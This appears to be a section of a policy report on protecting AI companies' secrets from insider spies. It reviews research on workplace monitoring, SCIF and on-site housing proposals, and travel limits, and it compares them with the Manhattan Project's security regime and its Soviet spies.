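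Psychologists have studied monitored workers for decades, mostly to find out whether monitoring makes them more productive. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 groups of people.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
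| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful behaviour at work | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means roughly that, if a company monitored half its staff, 55 per cent of the monitored half would report above-average stress, compared with 45 per cent of the others. But the average may understate the effect on real employees. Laboratory studies, which often last a few minutes, found no link with stress, while workplace studies found a correlation of 0.16.

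*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found a stronger link, with monitoring correlated at 0.19 with stress and 0.34 with a feeling of invaded privacy, though only four groups had measured the latter. It also found a small gain in task performance (0.11), which did not appear when the employer gave no reason for the monitoring. A later version of the analysis (Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues, 2022), covering 23,461 workers, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

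For a security team, monitoring's link with rule-breaking matters more than its lack of effect on performance. Chase Thiel, a management researcher at the University of Wyoming, told BRINK that he had found a strong correlation between monitoring and misconduct ranging from lateness to theft and sabotage. He attributes it to employees losing their sense of agency. Some of the correlation could also arise because employers have more reason to monitor workplaces where staff already break rules.

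Many of the workplace studies took place in call centres, where software times each call and managers use the results to judge staff. AI researchers may hardly notice an employer quietly logging file access, so these findings probably overstate the effect of basic security logging. They apply better to more intrusive measures, such as reading messages or recording screens. Nobody has published a study of how security monitoring affects loyalty or misconduct at an AI company.

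Ravid, White and colleagues also found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, which is another reason to show staff the monitoring rules in advance. The company could still keep the alert thresholds secret. Publishing the other rules would help a spy a little, but a competent spy would assume that the company logs file access anyway.

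## Secure sites, travel limits and living on site

Physical measures make it harder for every employee to carry a secret out of the building or meet someone who wants it. Unlike screening and monitoring, they don't depend on identifying the few disloyal employees, so they inconvenience loyal staff too.

### From bag searches to company housing

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place these measures at ISL4 and ISL5. They appear here in rough order of severity.

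| Measure | Level | What a researcher could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Exit screening | ISL4 | Leave a secure area without a possible search of bags and clothing |
| Rooms without outside devices | ISL4 | Take a phone, smartwatch or personal laptop to their desk |
| Remote work only from approved offices | ISL4 | Log in from home, a hotel or a shared workspace |
| Approval for foreign travel | ISL4 | Book a trip abroad without asking |
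| No remote work | ISL5 | Work on algorithmic insights anywhere but secured company premises |
| Travel restrictions | ISL5 | Visit some countries or attend some events at all |
| Onsite living quarters | ISL5 | Go home at night to a place the company doesn't supervise |

The milder measures mostly control what people carry and which areas they can enter. A ban on outside devices, backed by searches on the way in, might have stopped the recorder that Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly hid at OpenAI. A search on the way out would have caught it only if he took it home. ISL4 also adds biometric checks, such as fingerprint scans, for entry to high-risk areas. Linwei Ding allegedly had someone else use his badge at Google, and a fingerprint is much harder to lend.

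The office rules let a company control who else can see the screen. At ISL5, staff may not discuss the protected insights outside secure areas, and RAND's researchers make no exception for system failures. An engineer on call at three in the morning would have to drive in, which would push some people to live nearby even if the company didn't require it.

RAND says only that staff "might be required" to live on or next to the site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that this would reduce staff's exposure to outsiders and chances for unsupervised contact, and make oversight and protection more continuous. They also say that this rule and the bans on travel and remote work would severely limit how a company can operate.

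### What a SCIF requires

Most of the physical protection at ISL5 comes from the building. The US intelligence community's main directive on sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), ICD 705, dates from 2010. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) updated it in 2025, according to *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, 2025). ODNI's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the construction details but predates the update.

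The walls, floor and ceiling of a SCIF have to form one unbroken shell. *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, from the Society of American Military Engineers, explains that the walls must continue past any false ceiling or raised floor to the building's structure. Builders paint the walls to their full height so that a hole cut above the ceiling tiles would show. Doors need combination locks, secure hinges and alarms.

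Thiergart and colleagues adapt these rules for AI companies in their draft SL5 standard. The draft would ban windows unless a safety code requires them, and any window would have to be sealed and shielded. Soundproofing must prevent anyone outside from following a conversation. Metal shielding blocks the faint radio signals that electronics give off, and all equipment inside must use wired connections. Staff enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is out in the room, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers.

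A government SCIF needs official accreditation, which a company can't get without a government sponsor. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager would accredit the building. This would be faster, but the accreditor would work for a company that wants the building open.

A secure facility (SCIF) restricts staff only while they are inside it. Most American intelligence officers work in one and commute from ordinary suburbs, so the US government does not generally think that protecting its most sensitive secrets requires staff to live on site. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen also lived in those suburbs, and they met their Soviet handlers or left packages for them nearby.

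### City offices or remote sites

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner called for all research staff at the leading AI companies to work from SCIFs, for data centres as well protected as the most secure military bases, and for "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He didn't define the phrase, which could refer to leaving the site, the country or the job. He thought only the government could provide this kind of security.

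Aschenbrenner answers the worry about speed by arguing that although a 10 per cent slowdown hurts a company that accepts it alone, the country gains if every company accepts it and stops losing its secrets. But he also points to quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, whose staff could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation and mostly don't, to show how much companies could do with modest measures. Those firms work in ordinary city offices, so they are also some evidence that secrets held in people's heads can be kept without a compound.

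*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Gladstone AI, an American company that has advised the State Department on AI risk, recommends building new data centres far from cities, perhaps in the Midwest, and staffing them with cleared contractors or people vetted to an equivalent standard. Remote sites are harder to watch or infiltrate, are kept away from leaky municipal records, and mean fewer bystanders would die in an attack. The project would still be detectable, since a data centre of that size uses too much power to conceal. Gladstone wanted the government to supervise security but not run the project day to day, because most of the specialists it consulted thought officials would run it badly.

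These arguments concern data centres and fit poorly with housing researchers on site. Gladstone expects the data centre to attract sabotage and perhaps military attack, so it wants few people living nearby. A residential compound beside it would put researchers and their children inside the danger area.

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, objected on other grounds. He said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that if top engineers are told to live in rural North Dakota, "they're going to go work at a startup". Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, replied that the strictest rules would affect only small groups, because most research doesn't require reading a leading model's weights directly.

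Nevo's reply is convincing for weights, but more people need to know research insights. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, though probably only dozens at a given lab needed the key details of any one breakthrough. Dividing up its knowledge might let a company confine 30 people instead of nearly its whole research staff.

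The SL5 draft describes how researchers could work in secured offices in a city such as San Francisco instead of moving to distant data centres. Encrypted links would connect the offices to the data centres, and each link would use two encryption devices from different suppliers so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. The weights would stay in a locked-down part of the data centre, with connections too slow to copy out a whole model. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by the strongest states. If they can't, the case for moving researchers to the data centres becomes much stronger.

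Other proposals also don't require staff to live on site. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) doubts that a full Manhattan Project-style programme is necessary. He would require government-audited data centres and federal vetting, but only for the riskiest models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities with one-way data connections for running finished models, which companies could build today with proven technology. These would protect model weights but not research insights.

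### What living on site would change

A researcher who works 50 hours a week in a SCIF is outside it for the other 118. Living on site would bring most of those hours under some supervision, and its effect would depend on the kind of insider.

Living on site would probably do most to prevent leaks by careless staff, who could no longer be overheard in a San Francisco café or questioned by a friendly stranger at a playground. But neighbours in a closed community also talk, and a bar on the site would bring together people whose work the company had kept separate.

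Recruiters would find it harder to slowly build a friendship with staff who live on site. But if staff had four weeks of leave a year, recruiters would still have 28 days to meet them, and would know roughly when. They could also work through online contacts or relatives. Staff would be harder to coerce through a partner who lives on site, but no harder to coerce through parents in Shanghai.

A planted agent might benefit from living on site. Meeting a handler would be harder, but the agent would eat, drink and exercise with the staff of most interest, and would soon learn who was lonely or in debt. Living on site would also not stop staff who leave for a rival from taking everything they remember.

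Much of the burden would fall on families. A partner might have to give up a career, and children would attend whatever school the site could support. Friends and grandparents would need permission to visit. The company would also have to decide how thoroughly to vet partners, who never applied for a job there.

Company housing also makes losing access much more serious. An employee whose clearance lapsed because of gambling debts, or who fell under suspicion after reporting a blackmail attempt, could lose a salary, a home and a child's school place at once. Employees with such problems therefore have even more reason to hide them.

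A compound would also give a foreign intelligence service one place to watch. A camera near the only gate would record who came and went. If 300 researchers lived there with 500 relatives, and 200 cooks, teachers, cleaners and maintenance workers came in each day, the company would have 700 more people to protect or vet. Many of the workers would be paid far less than the researchers and would be easier to bribe.

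### Travel limits

Foreign trips give recruiters a good opportunity, as the GE Aviation engineer's talk in Nanjing did. Requiring approval for that trip would at least have prompted a conversation beforehand. RAND's ISL4 would require approval for travel, especially to high-risk destinations. At ISL5, staff would need a security review and a senior manager's consent, and some would not be allowed to go.

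China already restricts travel by AI staff at private companies. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported in May 2026 that some founders, researchers and executives, including people at Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. In September, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval, even for short trips.

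Nobody has published evidence that these limits have prevented a leak. A likely drawback, according to both reports, is that ambitious engineers may move abroad early in their careers, before the rules cover them. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, joked in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that returning to China might now be a one-way journey. The curbs did not surprise him, because American companies were offering pay in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

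An American company can make travel approval a condition of keeping access, but it cannot stop an employee from resigning and flying the next day. The rule would also be hardest on foreign-born researchers, who often have parents abroad. A company that takes three weeks to approve a trip to a dying parent will create a serious grievance that a recruiter could exploit. It should promise an answer within a day for family emergencies, and pay for a security briefing and a clean phone instead of refusing the trip.

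### Evidence from closed and remote places

The Soviet Union built ten closed cities for nuclear weapons work and left them off public maps. Residents needed passes to enter and leave, and in return they got better housing and better-stocked shops than most Soviet citizens had. Many came to like the arrangement. Kate Brown's history *Plutopia* (2013) describes how residents of Ozersk, a plutonium city in the Urals, voted to keep their fence after Soviet rule ended, partly because it kept crime out.

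The cities became a security worry when the privileges disappeared. Valentin Tikhonov's survey of nuclear specialists for the Carnegie Endowment, published in 2001, found that more than 60 per cent earned under $50 a month and 14 per cent wanted to work abroad. In 1996 the director of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk killed himself, apparently in despair because he couldn't pay his staff. In 1998 Russia's security service said it had stopped employees at a nuclear site in the same region from stealing 18.5 kilograms of nuclear material. The fence didn't prevent the plot, though it may have made the theft harder to complete.

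The Soviet closed cities are a poor guide to recruitment at an AI company, because the state was the only employer and a physicist in Ozersk had no rival offers. Patriotism and the draft helped wartime Los Alamos recruit. The closed cities are more useful as evidence of what happens when isolated experts begin to feel that their employer has broken its promises.

The US Air Force base at Minot, in rural North Dakota, is close to Ball's thought experiment. It is one of three bases for the country's land-based nuclear missiles. In 2013 the Associated Press reported that an unpublished RAND study had found signs of burnout in the missile force, and that the force's court-martial rate in 2011 and 2012 was more than twice that of the whole Air Force. In 2014 investigators found that dozens of launch officers at Malmstrom, a similar base in Montana, had cheated on proficiency tests. Boredom and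 constant inspections probably explain a lot of this, and AI research is less tedious than launch duty. But unlike Air Force officers, who owe years of service, engineers who felt the same way would leave, taking what they knew with them.

Spending the winter at an Antarctic station is like a short, voluntary version of living on site. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues found in 2004 that about 5 per cent of people who had wintered at American stations had symptoms that met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. Most coped, but they were screened volunteers who knew when they would go home. In a 2022 report for the National Science Foundation, 59 per cent of the women who responded said they had experienced sexual harassment or assault in Antarctica. At an isolated site the victim can't easily get away from the offender, and the employer controls the housing, the transport and often the complaints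 process.

The best evidence on rotation comes from mining. A 2018 study for Western Australia's Mental Health Commission surveyed more than 3,000 workers who flew to remote sites for a week or more at a time. A third reported high or very high psychological distress, about twice the rate in a comparison group, though some of the gap may reflect who takes such jobs. Workers who spent closer to equal time at home and on site tended to do better. Like AI researchers, and unlike Soviet physicists, miners can change employers. But many miners accept remote work because it pays far more than they could earn near home, while leading AI researchers can already earn very high pay in San Francisco.

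The nearest match in the technology industry is at Huawei. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that staff on its chip teams often sleep on site and are not allowed to go home during the working week, and that those on the most sensitive work have limited access to their phones. In a related government laboratory in Shenzhen, engineers recruited from ASML work under false names. China offered semiconductor experts from abroad signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000 and help with buying a home.

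Such a project can evidently use money and national purpose to recruit the people it needs, at least among recently retired engineers who have few other places to use their knowledge. Reuters gives no figures on how many people quit or how staff feel about the rules. The precautions did not keep the project secret, since several people familiar with the work talked to Reuters reporters.

### Cost, time and milder versions

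Nobody has published a price for a residential AI site, but the largest companies could afford to pay people to live on one. If 300 residents each wanted an extra $2 million a year, the total would be $600 million. That is 0.2 per cent of the $300 billion that, according to *America's Superintelligence Project*, the biggest cloud companies were expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. The harder problem is that a rival could match the extra pay and let people live where they like.

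Because secure sites are slow to build, the SL5 Task Force wants companies to prepare early enough to switch to the highest security level within six months of deciding to. A company could follow this approach by building secured offices now, planning housing beside them, and requiring staff to live there only if the threat becomes much worse.

It could also offer the housing as a benefit. Some staff would like a short commute and a guarded building, especially if a foreign government has threatened them. Staff who chose to live there would resent the rules less than staff who were required to, but a planted agent would volunteer too, so living there should never count as evidence of loyalty.

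Another compromise is rotation, in which a team lives at a secure site for the three months of an important training run and then goes home. This would protect the secrets while they are newest, but staff would return to ordinary life with fresh knowledge, and replacing them with a second team would double the number of people who have it. If one in 500 staff is a spy, the chance of at least one spy rises from about 4 per cent with one team of 20 to about 8 per cent with two. It would be better to keep one small team, give its members long breaks between stays, and guarantee their housing for several months if they lose access.

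## The Manhattan Project's security regime, and how the AI proposals compare

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, used nearly every security measure described so far. The US Army took over the work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. About 200,000 people eventually took part in the American, British and Canadian atomic programmes. Supporters and critics of strict security can both cite the project, because Soviet spies infiltrated it but, as far as anyone knows, German and Japanese spies did not.

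### Background checks and their shortcuts

At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, the Army cleared everybody before they started work, which often took a long time, according to the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973). Across the whole project, most employees went through only a routine check. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* explains that investigators looked further when the first results were worrying or contained too little information, which was typical of scientists who had recently arrived from countries under Axis control. If someone with scarce skills had a bad record, project leaders weighed the skills against the record, and Groves later wrote that "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

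Officials were making such exceptions before Groves arrived. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, a leading fission scientist, because he had signed petitions it considered radical. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, overrode the refusal. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, Bush reasoned that people were already speculating about fission in public, so it was safer to bring in scientists with suspect politics, swear them to secrecy and watch them than to leave them outside, free to talk.

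The best-known exception was J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom Groves chose to direct Los Alamos in February 1943. Oppenheimer had given money through Communist Party channels until the spring of 1942, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former party members. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer on the West Coast, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the party. Pash suggested replacing him or training a deputy who could take over, but preferred to keep him, warn him, and give him two bodyguards who would also report on him. Pash expected Oppenheimer's ambition to keep him in line, because the bomb would make his reputation.

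In July Groves ordered the security staff to clear Oppenheimer regardless of the information they had about him. "He is absolutely essential to the project," he wrote. Groves admitted four years later that no agency concerned only with security would have cleared him.

The government withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, although nobody has shown that he passed on secrets. But he had not fully cooperated with investigators. In August 1943 he told Pash that a friend was carrying information from staff at the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory to the Soviets, then refused to name the friend. He named Haakon Chevalier only when Groves ordered him to. Chevalier lost his university job, though he probably never passed on anything secret.

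The Army made its broadest security exception for allies. Britain certified in writing that its scientists were trustworthy, and the Army did not ask how Britain knew, because Britain was a sovereign country. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, traced three of the project's worst known or suspected betrayals to people who came in this way.

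### Groves's compartments and the open colloquium

Under Groves, the Army applied the need-to-know rule well beyond research. It split up its factory blueprints, had suppliers make and assemble equipment in different places, and told plant managers to divide orders for raw materials among several firms. Workers at one uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, received a plausible but false account of what they were making. Groves thought the rule also made people more efficient, because they would "stick to their knitting".

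The research laboratories needed written agreements to share information with each other. In June 1943, Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what Los Alamos and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago could exchange and who could exchange it. The most sensitive questions had to wait until Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader visited Chicago. Groves also forbade any discussion of production schedules, although Los Alamos needed them, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*.

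Oppenheimer softened the rule inside Los Alamos, so that the laboratory worked as one large compartment. He accepted tight controls on contact with the outside world but insisted on free discussion within the laboratory. Staff could read any document that would help their work. A weekly colloquium covered the project's problems, and when Groves complained that the speakers gave away too much, he and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientific staff but not technicians.

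Many scientists hated compartmentalisation. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month and went back to Westinghouse, complaining that the policy left people working with "three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, who later organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the project by 18 months. He said nobody realised in time that they could get enough uranium-235 for a bomb, because the relevant facts were in different compartments. James Franck conceded in 1945 that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said it had wasted considerable talent and time.

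### Mail, telephones and the fence

The Army chose Los Alamos partly because it was remote. A fence nearly three metres high, with 159 floodlights, surrounded the technical area, and a second fence enclosed the town where staff and their families lived. Military police checked passes at the gates. Engineers fitted an alarm to the inner fence, but strong winds set it off so often that the guards stopped using it in January 1945. The physicist Richard Feynman found holes in the outer fence big enough to walk through. *Guarding Science* (Piccolo, 2022) quotes his story of repeatedly leaving through the gate and returning through a hole, until the sergeant noticed that he never came in through the gate.

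At first residents could leave the area only in emergencies. In autumn 1944 the Army began to allow local trips, though the Department of Energy's account says that Santa Fe and Albuquerque remained off limits. Security men watched the nearby towns. Employees needed the Security Office's permission to take holidays and could not have visitors, and their relatives could not settle within 40 miles. New Mexico did not let residents vote in the 1944 presidential election because they lived on federal land, although it still expected them to pay state income tax. Only those who could get an absentee ballot from another state could vote.

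Mail censorship began in December 1943 and grew out of a rumour among staff that the Army was secretly opening their letters. The official history suggests that somebody may have opened a few by mistake, while Groves wrote in his memoir that he investigated every complaint and found nothing. McClenahan, in *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos*, quotes Groves's claim that some of the "more thoughtful" staff then urged him to introduce official censorship. If so, they preferred open censorship to secret censorship they only suspected, which fits later research on workplace monitoring.

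Los Alamos residents posted their letters unsealed. A censor read each one, then either sealed and sent it or returned it to the writer. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mail Censorship* (2018) lists the forbidden subjects, which included colleagues' names and professions, the number of people on site, and any location more precise than New Mexico. Censors opened incoming letters too, but Oppenheimer would not let them cut anything out. When the physicist Bob Carter received a letter from his mother with large pieces missing, Oppenheimer took him to the security officer and told the officer never to do it again. Feynman and his wife, who was in a sanatorium in Albuquerque, wrote to each other in code for fun until the censors demanded the key.

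The Security Office also listened to some long-distance telephone calls and read every telegram. It did not need consent because a War Department circular let commanders censor all communications to and from people under military jurisdiction.

### Undercover agents and 1,500 leaks

In 1943 Groves placed counterintelligence agents undercover in the project's offices, laboratories and plants. Other agents followed suspects while posing as hotel clerks, electricians or gamblers, and used hidden recorders and telephoto lenses. Leading scientists had bodyguards who doubled as drivers. Wellerstein describes a security memo about an agent who stopped the physicist Niels Bohr and his son, both extremely absent-minded, from walking into traffic.

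The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* reports, from the project's declassified history, that agents investigated more than 1,500 leaks of classified information, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks were accidental, and a typical offender got a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. In 1943 agents investigated clergymen in the South who were preaching about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

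The regime did catch some people who were helping the Soviet Union. In early 1943 investigators learned that Communists at the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to party members, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could and put them in harmless posts where it could watch them. In Chicago, a Soviet agent trained as an engineer had obtained considerable technical information by the time the FBI learned of his activities in April 1944. By then the Army had called up one of his contacts, a reserve officer, and sent him to northern Canada. It found secret papers in the contact's baggage and moved him to the Pacific.

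The security staff at Los Alamos, where the secrets mattered most, was small. The intelligence and security office had 35 people in March 1945, not counting the military police on the gates, and 133 by April 1946, months after the war ended.

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs joined the Communist Party in Germany and fled to Britain in 1933. The German consul in Bristol told the local police about his politics the following year, but British officials discounted the report because it came from the Nazi police. *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003) draws on files released by MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The files show that officials repeatedly asked whether Fuchs was politically active in Britain and were reassured each time because he was quiet.

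By late 1941 Fuchs was passing atomic research to Soviet military intelligence. He had volunteered through an exiled German Communist, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. In 1943 an MI5 officer read his mail for two weeks and concluded that he was unlikely to be in touch with anyone of interest. A colleague pointed out that a clever man in Fuchs's position would cause no trouble and might quietly pass secrets on, but MI5 cleared him. Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had hired him, vouched for him, according to Kassimeris and Price's *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (2023). Another officer thought he would be "rather safer in America", and in 1944 advised against telling the Americans about his politics.

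In New York, Fuchs handed papers to Harry Gold, an American courier for the Soviets. Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, and Gold lost touch with him until February 1945, when Fuchs visited his sister near Boston. They met twice more that year in Santa Fe.

American codebreakers exposed Fuchs by decrypting some of the Soviet Union's wartime cables in a project called Venona. The cables led investigators to two suspects, Fuchs and Peierls. MI5 read Fuchs's letters and tapped his telephone from July 1949 but found nothing, as when it had watched him in 1947. It could not use the cables in court without revealing that it could read them. An interrogator, William Skardon, spent months winning his confidence, and Fuchs confessed in January 1950. Time's *Worse Than Murder* reported that his name was in a notebook among the papers that had exposed a Soviet spy ring in Canada four years earlier,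 but that for a long time nobody made the connection.

### Theodore Hall

Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. At that age he had almost no past jobs, debts or travel for an investigator to check. Like Fuchs, he volunteered to spy. While on leave in New York in October 1944, he and a college friend, Saville Sax, looked for a Soviet official who would take them seriously and found one. Hall later gave the Soviets data on implosion, the method used to detonate the plutonium bomb.

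Saville Sax then became Theodore Hall's courier. *Bombshell* (1997), by Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, describes how the two arranged a meeting by letter, using verse numbers from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* as a code. A censor had no reason to stop letters that appeared to be about poetry.

Venona identified Hall as well. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing, and the decrypted cables were again too secret to use in court. He was never charged, and the public learned what he had done only when the US government released the cables in the 1990s.

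### David Greenglass

Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League in New York at 16. The Army drafted him, and either missed this or thought it unimportant when it sent him to Los Alamos in 1944 as a machinist. He worked on moulds for the explosive charges in the plutonium bomb, but the project's compartments kept him from knowing what they were for until his wife, Ruth, told him. She had heard it from the Soviet network, which was using her to recruit him.

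Ruth Greenglass moved to Albuquerque, outside the 40-mile zone closed to families. Gold called at the couple's flat there in June 1945, the day after meeting Fuchs in Santa Fe. According to the Department of Energy, Los Alamos residents could not visit either town, so either the ban had many exceptions or nobody enforced it strictly. Feynman's weekend visits to his wife in Albuquerque suggest that permission was not hard to get.

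After he confessed, Fuchs described Gold to FBI agents, who arrested Gold in May 1950. Gold led them to Greenglass the next month. The Joint Committee considered Greenglass the least useful of the spies it knew about. When Gold proposed visiting him a second time, Gold's Soviet superior said it wasn't worth the trouble.

### George Koval

Koval was a trained Soviet intelligence officer and an American, born in Iowa. He moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932 and earned a chemistry degree in Moscow. In 1940 he returned to the United States on a small tanker and, by his own account, walked through the control point in San Francisco with the captain's family.

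The US Army drafted the Soviet spy George Koval under his real name in 1943, trained him in electrical engineering and sent him to Oak Ridge, where he monitored radiation. He had top-secret clearance and a jeep, and his job took him all over the site. He used his leave to meet his handlers in New York, according to a book review published by the CIA (2021). In 1945 he moved to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that made the polonium device for starting the bomb's chain reaction.

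Koval told colleagues he was an orphan from New York. In the 1950s his old neighbours in Sioux City told the FBI that he had talked openly about his Communist beliefs as a boy. An investigator who had known to ask them in 1943 could have found this out. Koval had sailed for France in 1948 on a new American passport, years before the FBI spoke to them. The public learned of him in 2007, when Vladimir Putin honoured him posthumously, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*.

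### The lengthening list

In August 1950 the American codebreaking agency AFSA (1950) reported that the FBI had identified and arrested every major figure in the ring that stole the project's secrets. In April 1951 the Joint Committee named three people with access to atomic secrets who had definitely passed them on: Fuchs, Greenglass and Allan Nunn May, a British physicist whom a Soviet defector had exposed in Canada. Hall was still free, and Koval was living in Moscow. In 2019 historians confirmed another Los Alamos spy, an electrical technician named Oscar Seborer. An informant had told the FBI about him in 1955, but he had already left for the Soviet Union, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021).

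The official list grew from three to six over the next 68 years. The measures at the project's sites exposed none of the six.

### What the regime achieved, and against whom

The secrecy worked best against Germany and Japan. In early 1944 the project's leaders told senior officials that they had found no Axis espionage, only "suspicious indications". They never found any enemy sabotage either. When somebody drove nails into the power cables of an Oak Ridge plant, investigators blamed disgruntled workers. The Soviet cases show that failing to find spies proves little. Better evidence comes from Farm Hall, a country house where the British secretly recorded captured German physicists in August 1945. Several at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

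The Army had spread its security effort widely because it was trying to hide the project's existence, so every worker had to keep quiet, however little they knew. The Joint Committee thought this left too little attention for the small group who could really have helped the Soviet Union.

Compartmentalization limited how many people had broad knowledge of the Manhattan Project. The Joint Committee estimated that only a few hundred of the 200,000 people involved could have given away sweeping information of vital importance. This was an achievement, but the spies were concentrated in that small group. If "a few hundred" means 400, and the group included Fuchs, May, Greenglass, Hall and Koval, then one in 80 of its members was a Soviet spy, compared with one in 40,000 across the whole workforce. Anyone estimating the base rate of spies at an AI company should expect a similar concentration,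 so a rate for all staff will be far too low for the people who know the most.

The value of what the spies stole is uncertain. The Joint Committee estimated that they sped up the Soviet bomb by at least 18 months, and Szilard said that compartmentalization delayed the American bomb by 18 months. Neither figure is well supported. Szilard had opposed compartmentalization throughout the war, and the committee published its estimate within weeks of the conviction of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, Greenglass's brother-in-law and sister, for conspiring to spy.

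### The two regimes side by side

| | Manhattan Project | Proposals for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Routine checks, with fuller ones for doubtful cases; Britain's word accepted; Groves could overrule his officers | Disclosure forms checked against lawful sources and repeated every 13 to 18 months; little or no access to intelligence files |
| Compartments | Need-to-know almost everywhere, with open discussion among scientists inside Los Alamos | Need-to-know from the lower levels up, with no open laboratory at the highest |
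| Censorship | Army read private mail and every telegram, and monitored some long-distance calls; press kept silent by agreement | Company monitors work accounts and devices, but not private mail |
| Residence | Staff and families behind a guarded fence | Mostly secure offices in cities, with housing on site as a last resort |
| Travel | Emergencies only, then local trips from autumn 1944; permission for holidays | Approval for foreign trips, with bans for a few staff |
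| Undercover agents | Yes, in offices, laboratories and plants | None proposed |
| Legal authority | Military command, wartime orders and the draft | Contracts and ordinary law, unless the government takes part |
| Duration | About two and a half years at Los Alamos before the war ended | No end date |
| Alternatives open to staff | Few for civilians, none for soldiers | Rivals eager to hire them |

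The AI proposals are stricter on paper in some respects. No scientist at Los Alamos had to fill in a new disclosure form every 13 months, and RAND's top security level would rule out anything like Oppenheimer's colloquium. But the Army had powers that no company has, and it needed them for a much shorter time.

The Manhattan Project's official history attributes the project's secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front. AI staff have no common enemy of this kind, and some come from the countries their employers want to keep out. The Army could also draft the Berkeley suspects and keep them under watch, and Bush's reasoning about Compton depended on similar control. A company can only dismiss a suspect, who may start work for a competitor the following week, as Condon returned to Westinghouse. High pay gives staff a reason to stay, much as Pash hoped Oppenheimer's ambition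 would, but a rival can match it.

The Army also tried to hide the programme's existence. In June 1943 the government asked every editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy, and it told only a handful of congressional leaders what the money was for. The secrecy was still incomplete. Seven Indian scientists visiting the United States in early 1945 asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee, and insisted to alarmed officials that they had worked out that it existed. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and told Stalin that this suggested they were working on a weapon. An AI company, by contrast, advertises its results and sells access to them. Rivals therefore know what is possible and roughly when it was achieved, so the company can hide only its methods.

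Passing on secrets was also slow in 1945. A spy had to write or sketch what he knew, wait for leave or a free afternoon, and meet a courier who had crossed the country by train. The Soviets lost contact with Fuchs for about six months at a critical time when he was sent to Los Alamos, even though nobody there suspected him. A researcher with a phone could send the same pages in a few seconds. Isolation would therefore delay a modern spy much less, unless the company also controlled every device within reach.

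### Did it fail, or did it succeed?

Critics of strict security say the Manhattan Project's regime failed because it could not keep spies out even with an army, a fence and a censor. The criticism is fair about vetting, but better methods would not have stopped Fuchs. The British already had the information they needed about him, but they asked the wrong question about it and then kept the answer from the Americans. An AI company takes the same risk when it accepts a supplier's or partner's clearances without seeing the evidence.

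That criticism is less fair to the other measures. The regime broke up spying at Berkeley and Chicago, and nobody can say how many more people would have talked without it. Its weak points were people whose jobs crossed compartments, such as Fuchs in the theoretical division and Koval, who monitored radiation.

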